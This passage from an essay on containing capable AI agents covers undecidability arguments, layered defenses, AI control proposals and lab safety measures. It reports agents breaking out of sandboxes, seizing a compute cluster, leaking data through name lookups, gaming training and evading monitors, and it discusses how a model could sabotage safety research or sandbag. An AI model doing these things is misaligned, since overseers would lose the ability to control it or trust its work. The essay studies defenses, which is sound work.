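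The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research center at Cambridge University, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise prove properties of particular programs.

Some cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, including cases of the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard such problems are. A busy beaver is the simple abstract machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with a given number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In an earlier draft, Alfonseca and colleagues (2016) noted that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024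 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof.

CSER also suggests building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is little help with coding agents, which people use because they can write and run new programs. For these agents, it is better to limit what any program can do. Rice's theorem, the general result behind this kind of argument, applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. On a disconnected computer with no credential for the customer database, no program can delete the database's records, so nobody has to predict which programs would.

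A time limit works similarly. Nobody can always predict whether a program will stop by itself, but the operating system can stop any program after an hour. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that the properties of AI systems designed always to halt can be checked in principle, although halting doesn't make them safe.

The proof even uses isolation. Its second step assumes that running the first program does no harm, whatever it computes, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. (An abstract machine is isolated by definition. With a real computer, somebody has to do the isolating and may get it wrong.)

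Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that approximate checks can work, with an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but never zero. They also argue that the restrictions needed for formal proofs would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty, which require information about the whole world. That may be true of proofs about the AI, but a company can instead prove properties of the box, which can be a small and simple piece of software. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also disputes how Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to traits such as being contained.

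The computability argument rules out a perfect test for dangerous programs, but it doesn't show that any particular confined system is unsafe. Whether a real boundary holds against a very capable agent depends on how people built the boundary.

### Five things a layer can rest on

Layers work for different reasons, and better agents affect some of those reasons much more than others.

Some layers work because few people know of a flaw that would get past them, as the V8 sandbox did before its 19 bugs were discovered. Others, such as a filter that stops most attempts but not all, depend on the attacker's limited patience. Approvals and code reviews depend on human judgment. An offline backup works because the agent has no access to it. A few layers rely on a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property.

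Many real layers depend on more than one of these. Cowork's virtual machine protects the user's keychain by keeping it outside the machine, but it also relies on nobody finding an exploitable flaw in the virtual machine software. When agents improve, people should look first at the part that depends on the agent's limitations.

### Flaws that nobody has found yet

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes much of cyberdefense as finding vulnerabilities at least as soon as attackers do and then patching them. This has been manageable partly because finding serious flaws used to take scarce experts a lot of time.

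That is changing quickly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Anthropic had discovered that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. It describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April, as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. The July agents found unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server as a side task while trying to pass a test.

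Models have also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a method that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

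A layer that depends on a flaw going unnoticed will probably fail against such models. This includes the lists of forbidden commands discussed earlier, which already fail against a moderately inventive agent. A software boundary that engineers keep repairing is more likely to hold, but only if they can fix flaws as fast as the models find them.

### Agents that don't get tired

SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*, a commentary on the July intrusion, notes that a capable human could have found the same flaws. It says the agents differed in being able to go through thousands of failed actions and keep working for days. A defense that relies on intruders losing patience is likely to fail against such agents.

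An agent's chance of getting through also depends on its skill. In the earlier calculation, 1% of failures set off the alarm, and an agent that succeeded on 0.1% of attempts had a 9% chance of ever getting through. If better agents succeed on 1% of attempts, that chance rises to 50%. Making the alarm ten times as sensitive brings it back down to 9%. But if the agent instead learns to avoid notice, so that only 0.1% of failures set off the alarm, its chance rises to 91%.

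The last case is a real worry. In the interview with Patel, Cotra says the July agents hardly thought about people. On July 19, agents that had just taken control of an OpenAI cluster made so much noise that the security team shut them down quickly. Cotra doubts that staying quiet would have been much harder than what the agents had already done. For example, they could have watched the company's Slack messages for signs that anyone had noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the labs moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models.

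Some barriers can withstand a persistent agent even if enough attempts would in theory get past them. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an agent trying a trillion every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A shortcut could change this, as in HAWK's case. If an attack cut a key's effective strength from 128 bits to 64, the agent could try every possibility in about seven months at the same rate.

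### Agents that are good at persuasion

Nearly every system relies on human judgment as a layer of defense, and Sourbut observes that people are often the most vulnerable points in a system. People already approve most requests that agents make.

The evidence on AI persuasion is mixed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly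 persuasive conversation.

Neither study tested whether an AI could talk an engineer into breaking a security rule, which is a different act from giving money to charity or changing one's mind about a policy. Averages can also be misleading, because an attacker may need to persuade only one person. If an agent approached 300 employees, and each had an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would give in is about 95%.

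A human maintainer's refusal to approve malicious code was valuable in AISI's July tests, but it is weak evidence of how maintainers will respond to agents that are better at deceiving them. Human review will probably lose value as agents become more persuasive and their work becomes harder to follow. It will lose less if reviewers don't talk to the agent, if two people have to agree, and if they can approve only actions whose damage could be repaired.

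### Authority the agent doesn't have

Withholding access is the restriction least affected by the agent's abilities. If the cloud keys are on another machine, writing better code brings the agent no closer to having them. The agent also can't overwrite a backup disk that is unplugged.

The agent can still look for another route to the same authority. It might break the boundary, trick a confused deputy (a program that has the authority and can be induced to misuse it) or persuade a person. All three become easier as agents improve. Sourbut notes that even systems meant to be isolated from networks can sometimes be breached with ingenuity or a little help. So besides noting that an agent has no key, someone has to list the ways it could get one and ask what each depends on.

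Physical limits hold up particularly well as agents improve. Even if a more capable agent compressed two terabytes of model weights to a tenth of their size, sending them through RAND's 400-kilobyte-an-hour connection would take 57 years. If the limit is in the hardware, the agent would have to find another way out or get someone to replace the cable.

### What 123 proofs leave out

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A correct proof covers every input within its scope, so an agent cannot find one there that violates the property. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, and a clever agent can search the rest for one that fails. Formal verification is the one kind of layer that better agents may make stronger, because they can write the proofs.

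Until recently the main obstacle to formal verification was labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude patched bugs before completing the proof. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, since the seL4 team proved that a whole kernel behaves as its specification requires, while Claude proved selected properties of each library. Even so, proofs of this sort no longer need years of expert work for each piece of software.

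Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, because a separate, much simpler program checks every step. People do still have to read what the proof establishes. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided that they are single-threaded and the input is no larger than a set size. It doesn't cover security problems unrelated to memory.

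A correct proof can also rest on a false assumption about the rest of the system. For example, a proof about a browser's code wouldn't have stopped Spectre unless it had also modeled the processor's side effects. A proof about a sandbox wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's tests with Irregular either, because somebody had left the environment connected to the internet.

The specification can be wrong. A proof that Cowork's network filter let traffic through only to approved addresses would not have stopped the attacker from uploading the user's files through one of them. If a hostile model writes both the specification and the proof, it could deliberately leave such a gap, and the checker would still accept the proof.

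A system built from verified parts is not necessarily secure. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) cites a result by McCullough that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. It also mentions work on measuring how much forbidden information leaks through a series of individually safe answers. The paper's overall reading of the literature is pessimistic about controlling unrestricted systems indefinitely, but it notes that many researchers consider the problem somewhat easier when a system has hard constraints.

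A formal proof is most useful for small components that much else depends on, such as the kernel, the program that checks signatures or the monitor that holds a key. An agent that can't break a verified component has to attack one of the proof's assumptions. These are a narrower target, and defenders can at least list them.

### Defenders with the same models

The usual reply to the growth version of the objection is that defenders can use the new models too. Defenders also have some advantages over the attacker, since they can search their own code before releasing it, change a design that keeps failing, and remove a flaw for every user at once. HAWK's weakness did no damage because its designers heard about it in time.

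How well this works depends heavily on how fast people install repairs. Suppose attackers discover four usable flaws a year in a boundary, at random times, and each stays open for 30 days. At any given moment, there is a 28% chance that at least one is open. If better models raise the rate to 40 flaws a year, the chance rises to 96%. If defenders then cut the repair time from 30 days to three, the chance returns to 28%.

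By the same figures, two independent boundaries of this kind are both open about 8% of the time at the old rate. At the new rate, without faster repairs, both are open about 93% of the time. Defense in depth then adds little protection, because each layer is nearly always open.

A model may find a flaw in hours, but patching it can still take months. Engineers have to write the patch and make sure it doesn't break anything, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. The SamSam attackers exploited flaws that people had identified years earlier. Faster discovery makes that delay more dangerous, even if defenders and attackers find each flaw on the same day.

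Defenders don't always have the same models as attackers. Patel notes that the best model available to the public at the time of his interview had been in use inside Anthropic since February, so outsiders were about six months behind. Commercial safety filters can widen the gap. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, observes that in the July intrusion these filters applied to the people trying to investigate the attacking agents but not to the agents themselves. Inside an AI company, the agent that needs containing may be the company's most capable model, in which case defenders have to rely on weaker models or on copies of the same one.

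Checking everything is also expensive. Say a company depends on 2,000 programs, and that a search as thorough as the one that broke HAWK costs $100,000 for each. Checking them all would cost $200 million. If one program in a hundred has a serious flaw, an attacker who searches them in random order would expect to find the first after spending roughly $10 million. (An agent that is using its employer's computers isn't paying for the search at all.)

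Defenders spend less when they share the work, since a proof about a popular open-source library helps everyone who uses it, and when they have less to check. If 1,900 of those programs run where they can't reach anything valuable, the company can concentrate on the other 100 and on the boundary between the two groups. Least privilege was already good advice in 1975 for other reasons, and it also limits how much software the defenders' models have to search.

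### What growth defeats, weakens and leaves standing

| What the layer rests on | Example | What a more capable agent changes | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce knowledge of a flaw that nobody is repairing | A list of forbidden commands | It finds the gap and keeps using it | Defeated |
| Scarce knowledge of flaws, with prompt repairs | A virtual machine or browser sandbox | It finds new flaws more often | Weakened, depending on how fast people patch |
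| Patience, with unlimited attempts | A filter that misses one attempt in a thousand | It makes more and better attempts | Defeated |
| Patience, with an alarm and a final shutdown | The same filter with a working monitor | It needs fewer attempts and may avoid notice | Weakened |
| Human judgment | A developer who approves each command | It is more persuasive and its work is harder to follow | Weakened, and probably defeated if one person is the only barrier |
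| Absent authority | An unplugged backup, or a limit built into a cable | It searches harder for another route | Left standing if every other route is closed |
| Mathematical proof | A verified kernel | It looks for false assumptions | Left standing within those assumptions |

These verdicts concern agents somewhat better than today's. With a superintelligence, nobody can be confident of having listed every route, and the verdicts in the two bottom rows would depend on facts about physics and people that the defenders may not know. Even a superintelligence would have to find a route that exists, though, and greater intelligence doesn't let an agent recover a key that was never stored within its reach.

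A layer of defense may still be worth paying for even as improving agents weaken it. For example, a company that expects ten incidents a year at $10,000 each might consider a filter that costs $15,000 a year. The filter would stop 60% of incidents at first, but that share would halve every six months as agents improve. It would save about $32,000 in the first year and only about $8,000 in the second, so the company should buy it now and expect to drop it after a year.

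However, better agents may also attempt more attacks. If the number of incidents quadruples in the second year, the filter saves $32,000 again, even though it stops a much smaller share of them. The company would also suffer far more harm that the filter doesn't stop, so it would be wise to spend the first year moving its keys and backups out of the agents' reach.

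## What this means for AI control proposals

People who work on AI control see whole systems much as that company sees its filter, as worth having for as long as they work. AI control refers to measures intended to keep outcomes acceptable even if a model is deliberately working against its overseers. People can plan for this without believing that today's models are doing it.

### Control, alignment and security

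Alignment tries to shape a model's goals, or at least its tendencies. Ordinary security keeps outsiders out and mostly trusts the people and programs a company has let in. Control uses many of security's tools, such as sandboxes, logs and approvals, but applies them to a model that is already inside and has a legitimate job.

A single incident can raise issues of operational security, alignment, and control. After Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Those diagnoses don't cover the control question of what the same models could have done if they had set out to cause damage and hide it.

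OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. These methods estimate what a model tends to do. A control test assumes bad intentions and measures how far a model gets when it attacks the safeguards as hard as it can, so a system can fail the test even if its model is well behaved.

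### A claim with a limit

Control is meant for models that are capable enough to be useful and dangerous, but not capable enough to defeat every safeguard around them. Its proponents therefore concede the growth version of the futility objection in the long run, because a sufficiently capable model may get past anything its overseers can build. They deny that restrictions are useless before models reach that level. They also accept that any single layer may be bypassed, which is why they want several.

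The claim is useful only if somebody can tell which side of the limit a model is on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities needed to cause harm unnoticed. Anthropic's confidence in the later claims varies with the threat. It considers catastrophic harm from internal use "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, though it also argues that severe misalignment of this second kind is very unlikely. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that these capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

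Outsiders have reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate section on automated AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If two organizations with extensive private data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, nobody should expect a clear signal when control stops working.

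### Four outcomes and two tests

Control proposals have to deal with several feared outcomes, and the tests for portable and durable harm separate them well.

| Outcome | Portable? | Durable? | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of its own weights | Yes, once a usable copy is out | Not necessarily | Move a very large file across a network boundary |
| Unauthorized copy running inside the laboratory | Not while it stays inside | Yes, until somebody finds it | Get computing power and permissions nobody gave it |
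| Subtle sabotage of safety research | Yes, if people use the results elsewhere | Yes | Its assigned work, done slightly badly |
| Harmful advice that people follow | Yes, once somebody has read it | Yes, if the decision is hard to reverse | Answer a question |

Theft of the weights is the clearest case for layered safeguards. The harm is irreversible, but the model has to send the weights out first, and limits on outgoing data can make that take months. Each safeguard therefore has something specific to detect or block. A failed attempt is also hard to explain away, since few legitimate tasks involve sending out large parts of the weights.

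An unauthorized copy inside the laboratory, which Cotra calls a rogue deployment, has to keep using the laboratory's computers, so defenders get another chance to notice it each day it runs. If they can list every approved job that uses a model and block any other use of a model, the copy has to forge an entry on the list or find machines that the list doesn't cover. The agents that gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster in July might have been able to find such machines. The layers of defense therefore need to include a check on which machines are running, kept somewhere that people or agents with administrator access to the cluster can't change it.

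Sabotage of safety research is much harder to stop, because the model needs no authority beyond what the work requires. Suppose a laboratory asks a model to test whether a new monitor catches dangerous behavior. The model could make the monitor look better than it is by choosing slightly easy test cases. It could do this without moving files out of the laboratory or escaping its sandbox. Backups don't help much either, since they would preserve the misleading result.

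OpenAI describes a related problem with a long-running model that took a series of steps to get around a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable, but together they produced an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. The model had openly told the user what it was doing, which a saboteur presumably wouldn't do, and deliberately bad research can look very much like an honest mistake.

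Random checks help against sabotage that requires many separate acts. Suppose a model runs 200 experiments, and people carefully repeat ten of them, chosen at random. If the model spoiled 40, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 90%. If it needed to spoil only four, the chance is about 19%. If the flaw is so subtle that a repeat reveals it only one time in five, the chance of catching the sabotage in the second case falls to about 4%. Anthropic's Risk Report treats "diffuse sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks, separately from other reversible threats, but still concludes that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated. These figures suggest that this conclusion depends heavily on the sabotage being spread over many tasks.

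Advice is harder still to control. If the model tells an executive that a safety test is adequate, or tells the developer that a check in auth.ts is redundant, the person who acts on the advice already has the authority to do so and is in effect a confused deputy. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help, because the advice is the output the user asked for. The remaining defenses are to have someone else check the advice and to keep important decisions reversible. OpenAI does recognize the danger, since the governance framework it published in May, described in OpenAI (2026), covers harmful manipulation alongside loss of control. But there is no equivalent of the network boundary where a monitor could raise an alarm.

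So a laboratory that has excellent defenses against theft and rogue copies can't assume it is equally well protected against sabotage and bad advice.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's changes since the Hugging Face intrusion mostly concern the first two outcomes. According to its technical report, OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes and required the code in them to run in small virtual machines. The report recommends overlapping, independent controls for each security objective.

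OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the current arrangement. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) covers it in detail in Japanese. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Training of the most capable models runs without an internet connection, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a boundary around the whole group of computers.

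OpenAI has its strongest models attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defenses. It is reassuring that the company found these holes itself, but less reassuring that its defenses still had holes after a summer of repairs.

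Once employees start using a model for real work, it may have access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. This is probably unavoidable, since an isolated model can't do most of the work employees want from it. But it means the strictest barriers stop applying at about the point where a hostile model would have the most to gain.

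OpenAI explained in August how the new monitoring works. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It first required the monitoring for training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool use by Astra, its next major model. By November the requirement covered everything frontier models produced in research and internal use.

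When the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A further system then does the stopping. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register of research jobs that use models, which halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese report, explains how it works:

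1. The monitoring system, or a person, marks a job as stopped.
2. The job asks for more output from its model, as it must do constantly.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.
4. If somebody disables or tampers with Control Room, the software refuses by default.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions. Because the check happens where the model runs, it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into the experiment. A stolen copy running on somebody else's computers would bypass the check.

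### Two and a half hours on September 20

OpenAI's new monitoring has already had one real test. On September 20, an agent in training was working on a search task when it found a misconfigured name-lookup service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. NVIDIA's guidance warned about leaks through name lookups. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that.

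Detection worked, and it was far faster than in July. The decision took much longer than 30 minutes, so either the 30-minute rule did not cover the alert or staff missed the deadline. The 35-second stop was a tiny part of the two-and-a-half-hour delay. Making the switch even faster will achieve little unless people, or an automatic system, also use it sooner.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks on two independent layers. Its monitors now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. The two layers protect much better than one as long as the same configuration mistake can't open both.

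OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to respond. Even if both happen on schedule, an agent could have about an hour to act where the automatic stop doesn't apply. In July the agents needed nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access, so a response within an hour would have been quick enough to prevent most of that. It would be too slow to stop an agent from sending out a signing key, which can take well under a second.

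### What is in force and what is promised

| Measure at OpenAI | Status, by its own account |
|---|---|
| Network blocks on two independent layers | In force, added after the September lapse |
| Monitoring of frontier models | In force for research and internal use |
| Pause if staff can't clear a serious alert in 30 minutes | In force as a rule for staff |
| Stop within 35 seconds of a halt order | In force for frontier research jobs, with extension to other research under way |
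| Automatic shutdown | In force for detected internet access; in August a goal for severe problems generally |
| Safety cases | Early guidelines published, full framework promised |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behavior.

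A safety case against theft of the weights might argue that a hardware limit makes copying slow, that monitors would notice, and that staff would stop the model in time. Each step needs its own evidence. If 300 realistic attacks on the monitor all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, about ten of 1,000 hostile agents would get past the monitor if each tried once. Writing out the case at least shows how much it depends on the other two steps.

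OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinizes OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying that the committee twice formally requested a delay to models.

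Besides a review, the same framework committed OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. Whether this counts as a halt depends on whether OpenAI's new standards were adequate, which OpenAI itself decides.

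Fortune notes that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to have such a policy. OpenAI's document for the European and Californian rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to its released models and, for the risk of models evading oversight, to some internal use. Much of what control is meant to prevent would happen before release.

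### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The current version took effect on July 8, 2026, before the company disclosed the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions that the company publishes a risk report every three to six months under the policy.

The August report is closer to a finished safety case than anything OpenAI has promised for later, since it breaks one overall judgment into claims that an outsider can dispute. It also distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats. Some of the controls it lists block an action in advance (weight security, sandboxes, review of code changes, and classifiers), while others monitor after the fact. After-the-fact monitoring can be good enough for a corrupted file that can be restored, but if weights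 were stolen, it would only show what had happened.

Anthropic's dated goals are easier to check than its general commitments. In February it set out to automate the search for ways past its own chemical and biological weapons filters, and to do so at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. The goal concerned misuse by people, though, so meeting it provides little evidence about defenses against a model working against the company.

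The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its measures to capability thresholds. It provides for safety case reviews before release when a model crosses a threshold, and extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. It has no published response times like OpenAI's 30 minutes and 35 seconds, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether Google DeepMind has kept its commitments.

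### False assurance

Critics worry that control makes people feel safer than they are. OpenAI had trusted its sandbox before the July intrusion and, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Anthropic's first search of its own test records was also falsely reassuring, because it missed the January incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found nothing else as serious, but it relied on Claude to report on its own behavior.

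A defender of control can answer that these failures came from not practicing it. OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running during the July tests, and a team that assumed its models were hostile would have turned them on. This is a fair reply about July, but it could excuse any failure. It is more persuasive when the company publishes its failures as they occur. OpenAI published six such reports in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and it now lets any employee propose an incident for publication.

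Surprise tests would settle much of this dispute. Outsiders who know the defenses could instruct a model to get around them, without warning the staff on duty. They could then publish how often the model succeeded, how long people took to stop it, and how many false alarms occurred in the same month. If companies relaxed their other precautions whenever the results were good, the critics would have a point even about controls that work.

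### Effort taken from alignment

Control also takes money and attention that could go to alignment. The 20% computing overhead is one example. OpenAI's containment work also delayed research in general, since many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to secure environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, so it evidently saw the conflict.

But developers can work on control and alignment together. OpenAI says it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, slowing progress on new models. Control tools can also produce findings that alignment researchers need. When OpenAI ran its monitors over old training records, it learned that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to the July model, and that training had rewarded them. It is now training models to recognize broken tasks and stop safely. Cotra's warning about merely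 penalizing the cheats that get caught also applies here.

Judging the criticism would require knowing how many people and how much computing power each company devoted to alignment before and after it expanded control. If those figures fell while the budget for training new models grew, the criticism would be right. It would also help to know how often a monitor's finding led to a change in training that still worked when researchers tested it with a different monitor.

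### The main route to catastrophe

The most serious criticism is that control is aimed at the wrong danger. Catastrophe may come later, from a model too capable for control to contain, a limit its proponents admit. It may come from accidental errors in safety research, with no hostile model involved, that lead people to trust the next system too much. Or it may come from a developer that uses no controls. OpenAI expects many outside models, including ones with published weights, to soon be about as capable as those of July.

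The usual reply is that control gives people time and useful work from the models. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from models weak enough to control and, if that is avoided, a 30% chance from later ones. The total risk is 37%. If control halves the first risk, the total falls only to 33.5%. If people also use the controlled models' work to cut the later risk from 30% to 20%, the total falls to 24%. Most of the benefit in this example comes from what people do with the time, and control by itself doesn't guarantee that they do anything.

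The reply is weakest on accidental errors. A model that writes plausible but mistaken safety research would pass every check designed to catch theft or a rogue copy. Repeated experiments and independent review would catch some of these errors along with some sabotage, so even someone who doubts that models will ever scheme has good reason to fund them.

A useful study would collect serious errors in AI-assisted safety research and determine how many came from deliberate underperformance, how many were honest mistakes, and which checks found them. If nearly all were honest mistakes that only expert reviewers noticed, laboratories should move money from containment to review. Evidence about the later danger is harder to get. The best available evidence would be cases where researchers used a controlled model to solve an alignment problem and the solution still worked for that model's more capable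 successor.
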